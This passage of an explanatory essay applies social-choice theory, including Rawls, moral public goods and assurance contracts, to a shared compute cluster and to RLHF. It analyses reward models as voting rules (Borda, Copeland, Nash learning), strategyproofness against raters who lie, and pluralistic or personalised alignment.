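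Buchanan and Tullock used the same reasoning to decide how many people must approve a decision. If one person can act for the group, decisions are quick but may harm the other nine. If all ten must agree, nobody can impose a loss on anyone else, but agreement takes a long time and any one person can hold out for favours. Someone who doesn't know which side they will be on should choose the number that minimizes the total harm from imposed losses and slow, difficult agreement. That number depends on the decision, so the ten might require nine votes to sell the cluster but let one person choose when to install updates.

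Harsanyi and Rawls each worked out alone what other people would choose. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought that this was why the two theorists disagreed, and that one person can't predict the outcome of a discussion among people with different lives. So they had real groups of five discuss how to distribute income and agree unanimously on a principle. Each member was then randomly assigned a place in the distribution and paid accordingly.

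The groups considered four principles. We illustrate them with five users and three possible schedules for a shared cluster. The fairer schedules waste some hours because the cluster has to switch between jobs more often.

| Schedule | Hours for the five users | Average | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 30, 20, 8, 2 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 30, 25, 18, 12, 5 | 18 | 5 |
| C | 16, 15, 15, 14, 10 | 14 | 10 |

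Maximising the average selects A. Rawls's *difference principle*, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, selects C. Maximising the average while guaranteeing everyone at least 5 hours selects B. The last principle maximises the average while limiting the gap between the largest and smallest shares. It selects B if the limit is 30 hours and C if it is 10.

Rawls predicted that people would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) had already begun testing both predictions in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*. Experiments supported the first but not the second. Of the 81 groups in the book, about 78% chose the highest average with a floor, 12% the highest average without one, and 9% a limit on the gap. Only one group chose the difference principle. In a later American experiment, 470 participants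 ranked the same kinds of principles from 1 to 4, and the principle with a floor had an average rank of 1.59. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch found in 2010 that only 13.7% of her subjects acted as the difference principle would require.

Dev's demand that everyone with a job get at least 5 hours is a floor of this kind, so it has a good chance of winning support. But the principle doesn't determine how high the floor should be, and Ada might prefer 2 hours. The experiments also involved small sums. People who accept some risk of losing a few dollars might be far more cautious about a risk of lifelong poverty.

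Frohlich and Oppenheimer also worried that people might accept a rule before they know their income, then resent it once they have earned something and feel entitled to keep it. But in one later experiment, groups that had agreed in advance on a rule for dividing their joint earnings mostly followed it afterwards, although nothing forced them to.

### Pooling hours for something everyone wants

Both methods divide the hours among private projects. But suppose all ten people would like a model that predicts disease outbreaks in a distant country. None of them will ever go there, so the model is a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. Each person has 10 hours and values an hour spent on the model, whoever supplies it, at 0.2 times an hour spent on their own project.

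| What Ada does | What the other nine do | Value to Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her hours | Keep theirs | 10 |
| Gives her hours | Give theirs | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| Keeps her hours | Give theirs | 10 + 90 × 0.2 = 28 |
| Gives her hours | Keep theirs | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |

Everyone prefers that all pool their hours, which gives each person 20, rather than that all keep them, which gives each person 10. But whatever the others do, Ada gets 8 more by keeping her hours than by pooling them. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up with 10.

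If *n* people agree to pool, each hour that Ada gives up brings *n* hours for the shared project, so pooling is worthwhile if *n* times the value of a shared hour is more than 1. That value must be above 0.1 with ten people, and above 0.5 with only Ada and Ben. So pooling helps least in a quarrel between two people who care mainly about their own work, and most in a large group. It also doesn't settle whether proteins matter more than speech, but it lets Ada and Ben use the hours in a way they both prefer to keeping separate shares.

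Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. He wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he would benefit equally no matter who paid to relieve it. Everyone might therefore be willing to contribute, provided everyone else did. He thought public pressure could ensure that people contributed in a small community, but much less easily in a large one.

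The AI researcher Paul Christiano later named such goods in *Moral public goods*. He imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, in which each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Christiano assumes that welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so he cares a million times as much about himself as about any one peasant. If he alone gives away a coin, the gift is worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping the coin. But if all thousand nobles give a coin each, the gifts together are worth ten times as much to him as the coin he gives up.

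If the nobles could vote for a tax on themselves, each would want a rate of about 45%. At that rate, the average peasant's income would rise from 1 to 5.5 and a noble's would fall from 10,000 to 5,500. Christiano concludes that his argument supports redistributing around half of income, but not redistributing enough to make incomes nearly equal.

Commenters on the post doubted that real altruism is like this. One thought it would be a coincidence if people cared just enough to vote for redistribution but too little to give anything themselves. Another asked why, if citizens really want to end poverty, their countries coordinate on pollution and arms control but, as far as he knew, not on foreign aid. He suggested that people might give to see themselves as good. He then conceded that he had forgotten the World Bank and hadn't known about the international target of giving 0.7% of national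 income. These examples weaken the objection, although the sums are small compared with what Christiano's nobles would vote for.

### Ten billion people and three goods

Forethought applies the argument to a very rich future. Its model has 10 billion people with 100 trillion dollars between them, who can buy three kinds of goods at a dollar per unit. "Basics" are food, shelter and personal luxuries. "Self-sims" are things that only one person wants, such as simulations of themselves. "Consensium" is anything that everyone values for its own sake, perhaps new civilisations full of happy people. Person *i* has the utility function:

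*u*ᵢ = √*x*ᵢ + 0.025*y*ᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x*ᵢ is what the person spends on basics, *y*ᵢ is what they spend on self-sims, and *g* is the total everyone spends on consensium. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*ᵢ), which shrinks as people get richer. The value of an extra dollar does not shrink for the other two goods, but a dollar of self-sims is worth 5 billion times as much to its owner as a dollar of consensium.

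| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion equal owners, together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

A single owner buys basics until another dollar of them adds no more than a dollar of self-sims would, and spends the rest on self-sims. This happens when 1/(2√*x*) = 0.025, which gives *x* = 400. With equal division, each person has 10,000 dollars and, by the same reasoning, spends 400 on basics and 9,600 on self-sims.

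If they all coordinate, each dollar a person gives up brings 10 billion dollars of consensium. That is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person, twice the value of a dollar of self-sims, so nobody buys self-sims. People now buy basics until 1/(2√*x*) = 0.05, or *x* = 100, and spend the other 9,900 dollars on consensium.

Each person's utility is √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260 when people act separately, and √100 + 495 = 505 when they act together. But someone who kept their money while everyone else contributed would have a utility of about 755. The model therefore has the same problem as the cluster, on a much larger scale.

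The gains from pooling can grow with the number of people, whereas the gains from trade between owners of private worlds are limited. If Ada and Ben each own half of everything, even a trade that makes both halves ideal for both of them can only double the value each gets. In another of Forethought's examples, a million people value self-sims a thousand times as much as consensium, and each gets a thousand times as much value if they pool everything to make consensium instead of making self-sims separately.

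Forethought concludes that society should spread power widely and be able to coordinate. In the model, at least 5 billion people must share power before consensium is worth buying. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will value their own projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. Nobody has data on what people would want in such a future, so these are guesses.

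### Preferences under which the result fails

The model assumes that each extra dollar of self-sims is worth the same to its owner. If each extra unit is instead worth less than the last, wide ownership can reduce spending on shared goods unless people coordinate. Suppose a person on the cluster gets √*x* of value from *x* hours of their own work and 0.5√*g* from *g* hours spent on the outbreak model. If one person owned all 100 hours, the outbreak model would get 20. If ten people had 10 hours each and didn't coordinate, it would get only about 2.4 hours in total, because each person would have so few hours that more time for their own work would still be worth a lot to them. If they coordinated, it would get about 71.

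Coordination doesn't always make up for dividing ownership. Suppose each person can use only 5 hours for their own work and values a shared hour at 0.05. Even if all ten coordinate, an hour given up is worth only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so everyone takes their 5 hours first and the model gets 50. A single owner would also take 5 hours, leaving 95 for the model.

Others may give away a fixed share of what they have, however much good it does. If each of the ten gives 10% of their hours to shared projects, the model gets 10 hours with or without an agreement. Forethought admits that this describes people today fairly well, since donors who learn that a charity does far more good than they thought seldom give much more of their income. This is a problem for the argument, because these are the only preferences on the list supported by evidence of how people behave now.

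Forethought replies that extremely rich people will run out of ordinary things to want. If they have any wish that never loses its appeal, most of their money will eventually go to it. Even if this is right, the wish may not be for something shared.

### Getting everyone to pay

Even when pooling would benefit everyone, something has to stop people from keeping their hours while others give theirs. One method is an *assurance contract*, under which people contribute only if enough others sign. If the contract needs all ten signatures, Ada has no reason to refuse, because the pooling won't happen without her. But one mistake or one stubborn person can then block it. If each person independently has a 95% chance of signing, all ten will sign only about 60% of the time.

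Suppose the contract needs nine signatures instead. Ada's signature matters in two cases:

- If exactly eight others sign, signing gives her 90 × 0.2 = 18 instead of 10, a gain of 8.
- If all nine others sign, signing gives her 20 instead of 28, a loss of 8.

She is indifferent when the two cases are equally likely, which happens when each of the others signs with 90% probability. If everyone signs with that probability, the contract succeeds about 74% of the time. The group could instead name nine people who must all sign, but then they would have to agree on who wouldn't have to.

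Large groups can do much worse. Forethought calculated how often a contract would succeed if it needed 90% of people to sign and cost each signatory a dollar. With a thousand people who value shared spending 1% as much as their own, it succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, it succeeds 0.001% of the time, although success would be worth 900 dollars to each of them.

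Repeated contracts might do better, though Forethought has looked at them less closely. But advanced technology might make the problem worse. If people can alter their own values, someone who expects to be asked for money could stop caring about the shared good. The organiser would then see no point in asking, and the others would pay for something this person had originally wanted.

Forethought also discusses cooperation that needs no contract. Under *evidential decision theory*, people treat their own choices as evidence about what others who think like them will choose. Suppose the probability that each of Ada's nine colleagues gives is higher by *r* if she gives. She loses 8 directly and expects to gain 9 × 10 × 0.2 × *r* = 18*r*, so on this theory she should give if *r* is above about 0.44. Forethought thinks this reasoning could extend to a vast number of distant civilisations, with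 enormous gains. People who think a choice should depend only on what it causes will reject this argument, because Ada's decision doesn't cause her colleagues to give.

Taxation is the most reliable method, and Forethought favours it, but it takes from people who don't want the good. Suppose six of the ten value the outbreak model at 0.2 and the other four don't care about it. The six could take everyone's hours for the model by majority vote.

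| | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their hours | 10 | 10 |
| Only the six pool | 12 | 10 |
| The majority takes all the hours | 20 | 0 |

If only the six pool their resources, they still gain and the four lose nothing. Forethought agrees that it would be better to let any set of people fund what they value without charging anyone else. But if the scheduler taxes only those who say they value the model, all six have a reason to say they don't. The group could limit how much a majority may take, or let each minority direct part of its own taxes to shared goods it values. Either would protect the four, but the model would be smaller.

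### Caring about people and cooperating with them

Contracts and evidential reasoning can make even a selfish person act for the common good, but Leake argues in *decision theory is no substitute for utility function* that cooperation can't replace concern for others. People who cooperate only for advantage give others weight according to their bargaining power, while people who care about others give them weight as moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally.

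As in any bargain, those with nothing to offer, such as a visiting student without hours or a flock of chickens, get protection only if some of the ten care about them. Likewise, the people in the country with the disease outbreaks get help because the ten want to help them, and they would have no way to keep that help if the ten lost interest.

Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) gives an everyday example of weighting people by power, which puts the greatest burden on those with the least power. The author's boss expected him at work by 9, although the boss's morning meeting usually ran until 10. The author lost an hour on most days so that the boss would never have to wait on the rare day when the meeting ended on time. The author reckoned that this made sense only if the boss's time counted at least seven times as much as his own.

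Someone could try to derive concern for everyone from self-interest by placing the chooser behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose as if they might have turned out to be anyone. A commenter suggested to Leake that a person who cares only about their own happiness would then maximise everybody's average happiness. Leake thought the reasoning was probably correct but said that such a person still isn't altruistic at heart, because they help others only to get a good policy for people in their own position.

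The distinction affects who is behind the veil. If Ada imagines that she might have been any of the ten, the exercise leaves out the student and the chickens. To include them, she has to believe she should also imagine being the student or a chicken, and she will see no reason to do that unless she already has some concern for them.

### When shared goals conflict too

Ada and Ben may disagree about fairness even when neither is biased. *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, a 2007 paper by the economist Alexander Cappelen and three colleagues, describes an experiment on this. Norwegian students invested money, and chance decided whether each student's investments doubled or quadrupled. The researchers then paired the students, and each student proposed how to divide the pair's total earnings.

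Suppose Ada invests 200 and her money quadruples to 800, while Ben invests 100 and his doubles to 200. People can defend three divisions of the 1,000:

| View of fairness | Ada / Ben | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone should get the same | 500 / 500 | about 44% |
| People should answer for their choices but not their luck | 667 / 333 | about 38% |
| People should keep what their money earned | 800 / 200 | about 18% |

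Nobody can observe a view of fairness directly, so the shares are estimates from a statistical model that allows students to be partly selfish. But no view had a majority, even among students at a single business school. If the ten are as divided as the students were, asking them about strangers will reveal the disagreement but won't settle it.

More thought may not lead people to agree either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people now agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to use them for. Small differences in their views may then grow as they think further, just as two people who walk from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform.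 The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

People can also agree on a goal that is too vague to settle their competing claims. Ada and Ben may both want the cluster to serve good science, but she thinks that means research on proteins and he thinks it means research on speech. A more specific goal would settle more claims, but fewer people would share it.

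Smaller groups with similar goals can break up a larger one. Suppose five of the ten are biologists, and each values an hour spent on a public protein database at 0.5 of an hour for their own use. If the five pool for the database, each hour given up is worth 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 to them, while pooling with all ten for the outbreak model is worth only 10 × 0.2 = 2. They leave for the database, and the other five then gain nothing by pooling for the model, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, the same as keeping the hour. Forethought expects the same on a larger scale from nationalists, who may prefer a good that a billion of their compatriots value highly to one that all 10 billion people value a little.

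The group appealed to global preferences because local ones clashed, and now the global ones clash too, which suggests a regress. The group could next ask Ada and Ben how two strangers who disagree about fairness should settle the matter. Suppose Ada answers 65/35 and Ben answers 60/40. Their gap has gone from 100 hours to 25 and then to 5, and they might be happy to split the last 5 evenly. But Ben could say that an equal split is a matter of principle and that strangers should never compromise on it. He would then answer 50/50 at every level, and only Ada would make concessions in each further round.

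Voting on the method has the same weakness. Before the ten can vote on which fairness rule to use, they have to decide how to count the votes, and with three rules on the ballot, each may lose to another in a head-to-head vote. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help them, since it doesn't specify how much weight each person's preferences should get.

The regress is less damaging if we ask only for a decision that people will accept. Ada and Ben need just one level at which both would rather go along with a procedure than keep fighting, even if they don't agree about fairness at every level. Many people accept a coin toss or a colleague's ruling without thinking it the ideal method. The procedure must also cover what happens while the argument continues. If the scheduler keeps using the old rule until everyone agrees on a new one, whoever does well under the old rule can keep it by refusing to agree.

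## Training one AI model on the judgments of many people

Even if Ada and Ben agree to let an AI system settle their disputes, somebody has to train it. The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train the system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise around one right answer. But when people want different things, fitting the reward model works like an election, and developers usually choose the voting rule for its statistical convenience.

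### How comparisons become scores

Let *r*(*y*) be the reward model's score for answer *y*. Under the standard *Bradley–Terry model*, the predicted share of people who prefer *y* to another answer *z* is:

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵗ)

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a wider gap moves the prediction towards 0% or 100%. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the best fit puts A's score about 0.41 above B's.

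With three or more answers, there may be no scores that match every share exactly, so training looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. Let *P*(*y*, *z*) be the actual share who prefer *y* to *z*. Each pair of answers adds this amount to the loss, the total that training tries to minimise:

−*P*(*y*, *z*) ln σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*z*, *y*) ln σ(*r*(*z*) − *r*(*y*))

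If we raise *r*(*y*) slightly, this amount changes at the rate σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) − *P*(*y*, *z*), which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, these differences cancel out across all the rivals *z*, so every answer *y* satisfies:

sum over *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) = sum over *z* of *P*(*y*, *z*)

The right-hand side is the answer's *Borda score*, named after the 18th-century voting theorist Jean-Charles de Borda. If we add ½ to both sides to count *y* against itself, the left-hand side compares every answer with the same full list, so it increases with the answer's reward *r*. An answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

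*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper on tournament outcomes by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The result assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score.

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into near certainty. In the ideal case, the trained system gives answer *y* with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* raised to the power β*r*(*y*), where β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher *r*. If the system was equally likely to give A or B at first, then with β = 1 it gives A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the raters. With β = 10, it gives A about 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters prefer B.

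### A copy that changes the winner

We can add a third answer, C, which is a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Everyone prefers B to its inferior copy, while only 60% prefer A to the copy. The fitted model scores B about 0.31 higher than A, which implies that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

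One defence of this result is that B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40%, and the Borda rule tends to favour answers that few people strongly dislike. Critics reply that the rule rewards blandness. Neither argument explains why B should win only when a bad copy of it is included. Developers usually get the answers for comparison by sampling from a language model, which often produces many versions of the same answer, so the number of copies may depend more on the sampling than on what people want.

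Some developers replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority, which is the *Copeland rule*. A wins because it beats both B and C. Replacing the choices has changed both the voting rule and the winner, though it looks like routine data cleaning.

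Another remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble others. Developers represent answers as points in a space, where similar answers lie close together. Each answer's weight is the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other answer, so a copy and its original split the weight that the original would have had alone.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to another answer, D, and 75% prefer D to B. A wins with a Borda score of 1.2, against 1.15 for D. If the developers add an indistinguishable copy of B, D wins 1.9 to 1.8, because D does better against B than A does. Halving the weights of B and its copy makes A the winner again.

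But the remedy doesn't make A win in the first example. Even if B and C each have half the weight of A, B still wins narrowly. The method's guarantee assumes that people split almost evenly between two answers as the answers become more alike, but in the example everyone prefers B to C. The developers also have to decide how to measure similarity, and a computer may rate two answers as similar when they differ by a single "not".

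### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Real reward models calculate every score from the same parameters, so they can't give each answer whatever score fits best. A change that fits one comparison better can fit another worse. Suppose a very crude reward model scores answers only by their length. Everyone ranks a polite answer of 100 words first, a rude one of 90 words second, and a rambling one of 300 words last. Two of the three comparisons favour much shorter answers, so the model learns that shorter is better and scores the rude answer above the polite one.

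Real reward models consider much more than length, but the same failure can occur whenever the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Halpern and colleagues report that Luise Ge and others proved this in 2024 for a broad family of loss functions that includes the usual one. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. People are rarely unanimous in practice, and the proof doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Even so, every standard voting rule respects a unanimous preference, and the Borda rule does too when each answer can have its own score.

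### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison also records which answer someone prefers but not how much. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent and picking at random, or half may badly need one answer and half the other. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Asking everyone the same question twice would help, because people who pick at random often contradict themselves. Halpern and colleagues describe similar results, in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population under mild conditions.

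The *distortion* of a training method measures how much reward people can lose because of this missing information. Suppose each person gets a reward between 0 and 1 from an answer, and picks one answer over another with probability σ(η × the difference in reward). A larger η means that people pick what is better for them more reliably. Distortion is the best possible average reward divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the best possible average reward.

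For large η, the distortion of ordinary reward learning is at least about η and grows no faster than η². No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. The guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable, because their choices then reveal less about how much better one answer is than the other. If η is 20, for example, people pick the better answer more than 99% of the time whether it is better by 0.25 or by 1.

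### Training without scores

*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the best possible distortion, about η/2, by comparing answers directly instead of giving each one a score. It treats training as a game between two versions of the system. Each version answers the same question, and the payoff is the share of people who prefer its answer. Training looks for the version that does best against its toughest opponent:

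choose π to maximise the minimum, over every rival π′, of *P*(π beats π′)

In the example with A, B and C, a majority prefers A to either of the others, so this version always gives A, whether or not C is included.

No such answer exists when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did when Ada, Ben and Carla voted on shares of the cluster. Nash learning would give each of the three divisions a probability of one third, so that no alternative could win more than half of the comparisons on average. The system's uncertainty then reflects a real disagreement that an arbitrary choice would hide.

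With η at 20, the guarantee still allows a worst case in which people get about a tenth of the reward they could have had. Nash learning also gives a minority nothing when there is a clear winner. For example, if 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, the ideal version always gives A. Exact copies of an option don't affect Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can, however close they are to the original.

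### Impact space

All these methods discard information about who made each judgment, so developers can't check who gains and who loses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates each person's preferences separately and then calculates how a system affects that person.

Suppose the assistant faces two choices equally often: whether to answer briefly or at length, and whether to warn a user before deleting old files. Ada values brevity at 3, while Ben values it at −2 because he wants to read the reasons. Both value a warning at 1.

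Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise the assistant's behaviour in an *impact vector*. Here it has two numbers: *x* is the probability of a brief answer minus ½, and *y* is the probability of a warning minus ½. An assistant that tosses a coin for every choice has an impact of (0, 0). Compared with that assistant, the gains for one question of each kind are:

Ada's gain = 3*x* + *y*, and Ben's gain = −2*x* + *y*

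Both numbers can range from −½ to ½, so the possible impacts form a square. In general, each question *z* has a vector α, which lists how its two answers differ on each feature, such as brevity. The impact is the average of α(*p* − ½) over all questions, where *p* is the probability of the first answer. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, called the *impact space*. Each person's gain is a weighted sum of the impact's coordinates, so finding the impact with the highest total gain is a standard linear optimisation problem, although the gains depend on the model's parameters in a complicated way.

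| Rule | Chance of a brief answer | Chance of a warning | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Highest total with nobody below 0 | 75% | 100% | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Random dictatorship | 50% | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Maximising the total leaves Ben worse off than a coin toss would. The second row adds a floor: nobody may gain less than 0. This amounts to counting Ben's preferences 1.5 times as much as Ada's. Brief and long answers are then equally good in total, so the floor determines how often the assistant is brief. Developers can set other floors in the same way, such as a rule that nobody may lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained.

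A floor protects Ben from harm, but he can still hurt Ada by lying. If he claims that brevity is worth −4 to him, long answers have the higher total, and the assistant gives them more often until Ada reaches her floor. The assistant is then brief only a third of the time, and Ben's true gain rises from 0 to about 0.83.

### Voting on each question

To remove the reason to lie, the assistant can settle each question by a vote that counts only which answer each person prefers. The votes can determine each answer's chance of winning in any way, as long as another vote for an answer never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. Ben can't gain by exaggerating, because the vote doesn't count how strongly he feels. He also can't gain by voting for the answer he dislikes, because his vote can't make that answer less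 likely.

The third row of the table shows one of these rules, *random dictatorship*. The assistant picks a person at random for each question and does what that person would want. Developers can do this without a lottery by having a single model give each answer with the right probability, or as close to it as they like, because a model that is brief half the time has the same average effect as one that obeys Ada and Ben in turn.

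However, the rule ignores strong needs. If 99 people slightly prefer a brief answer and one person badly needs a long one, the assistant is brief 99% of the time. In the worst cases, the rule achieves almost none of the possible gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how far the rule fell short of the highest possible total on four sets of real choices. They also tested how often their model of each person's preferences predicted choices that were not used to train it.

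| What people chose between | Gain lost by random dictatorship | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Victims in "trolley problems" | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses were far from the worst case, and they were smaller where majorities were larger. The trolley figure is less reliable than the others because its model predicts only 60% of choices, when guessing would get 50%, and so measures poorly what people gain. The food data came from only 19 people.

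Of the 2,387 people who rated language models' answers, some did worse under each of the highest-total rule, ordinary RLHF and random dictatorship than they would have with a coin toss. A floor at zero prevented this but lowered the average gain. A few people with unusual preferences caused most of that reduction. Removing any one of them from the data would have benefited everyone else, so floors give a group's members a reason to exclude the people the floors protect.

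The method assumes that a weighted sum of known features captures what each person wants, and that developers know which questions the system will face. Someone also has to choose the floors and each person's weight in the lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that developers using ordinary RLHF already make these choices, less visibly, when they select raters.

### Raters who lie to get their way

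People can manipulate the usual form of RLHF by lying about their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, A's supporters can put A back ahead of B by claiming to prefer the bad copy, C, to B. If all of them do so, B's Borda score falls from 1.4 to 0.8, C's rises to 1, and A wins with 1.2. A still wins if only slightly more than a third of them lie.

Wojtowicz and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF becomes strategyproof in one special case, when raters always choose the answer they prefer and the system then chooses each of two given answers about as often as the raters did. Ranking three answers and pushing the system towards the highest-scoring one gives raters a reason to lie again.

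Estimating each person's preferences and adding them up can be even riskier. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of one such method. The rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the features people do care about.

They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters can end up with only 1/*k* of the best possible average. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that always follows the same person, or one that chooses a person at random, picks that person's favourite, so the average is 0.1 instead of 0.99.

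The defence uses the median, as the group did when it took the middle report about backup hours. The system estimates how much each person values each feature from that person's comparisons alone, then takes the median for each feature separately. If Ada, Carla and Ben value brevity at 3, 1 and −2, the median is 1. If Ben claims −100 instead, the median stays at 1, but the average falls from about 0.67 to −32.

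Because these values are only estimates, the method works out a range of plausible values for each person and finds all the medians that could result. It then chooses the behaviour with the best outcome under the least favourable of those medians.

The method makes honesty almost the best strategy, provided the system can adjust each feature independently. If brief answers were always less accurate, for instance, a rater who wanted accuracy could have a reason to lie about brevity. With *d* features and *n* comparisons from each person, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Four times as many comparisons therefore halve it. The bound on the loss in average welfare has two main parts:

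√(*d*/*k*) and *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Adding raters reduces the first part but increases the second unless each rater also makes more comparisons. To double the number of raters without increasing the second part, developers need four times as many comparisons from each one. Both guarantees get weaker when a rater's comparisons cover only a narrow range of answers.

Like voting on each question, the median can fail to reflect a strong need. If two people value brevity at 1 and a third values it at −10, the median is 1, so the assistant is brief. The median gives no extra weight to extreme values, which guards against exaggeration but also discounts the third person's −10 if it is honest.

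### Whose ratings, and what happens when they differ

The choice of raters also matters, and so does how their disagreements are handled. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers came from a language model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to write as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy.

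Raters disagreed about 85% of the time when they rated the same answer for the same quality, such as toxicity. Some of the differences were between groups. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, so no group had a single view that a model could learn.

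The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized models on the ratings, using a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. They used the same number of ratings from each group they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. On the same measure, models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 4.6 points higher than models trained on Black participants'.

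One possible explanation is that people who see emotional awareness in more answers reject fewer of them, which gives the model less to learn from. Another problem is that a different AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. The researchers checked its scores against those of two human experts on 50 answers. But if men and women disagree about what is toxic, one outside judge's scores can't show which group's model is less toxic by that group's own standards.

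The treatment of disagreement had larger effects. The researchers prepared the same toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with an untrained version:

| What the researchers kept | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
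| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the advantage may come from having more training examples, since this method keeps several ratings for each answer. But averaging did nearly as well with only one rating per answer, so the number of examples probably isn't the whole explanation. Having too few examples may well explain the weak result in the last row, since raters fully agreed on only about 15% of the answers.

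Rating on a five-level scale also reduced toxicity about 22% more than choosing between two levels, perhaps because it let people express how strongly they felt. These results don't show that keeping disagreement is fairer, because a model can become less toxic by learning from everyone and still settle every contested question in favour of the same people.

### A separate model for each user

Developers could avoid many of these conflicts by giving each user a different model. A 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for this approach. In the example with Ada and Ben, a brief assistant for her and a thorough one for him would give her a gain of 2 and him a gain of 1.5. The total of 3.5 is more than twice what any single assistant could achieve for both. Ada also has no reason to exaggerate, because her reports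 affect only her own assistant.

Few users make enough comparisons to train a model of their own. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a small number of common patterns from everyone and then estimate each user's mixture of them from a few choices. If the patterns are "brief", "friendly" and "technical", a few comparisons may be enough to estimate Ada's mixture. But someone who wants something outside those patterns gets the nearest mixture of what other people want, and a new user gets little more than a guess based on the group. The system still combines many people's preferences, but the effect is less visible.

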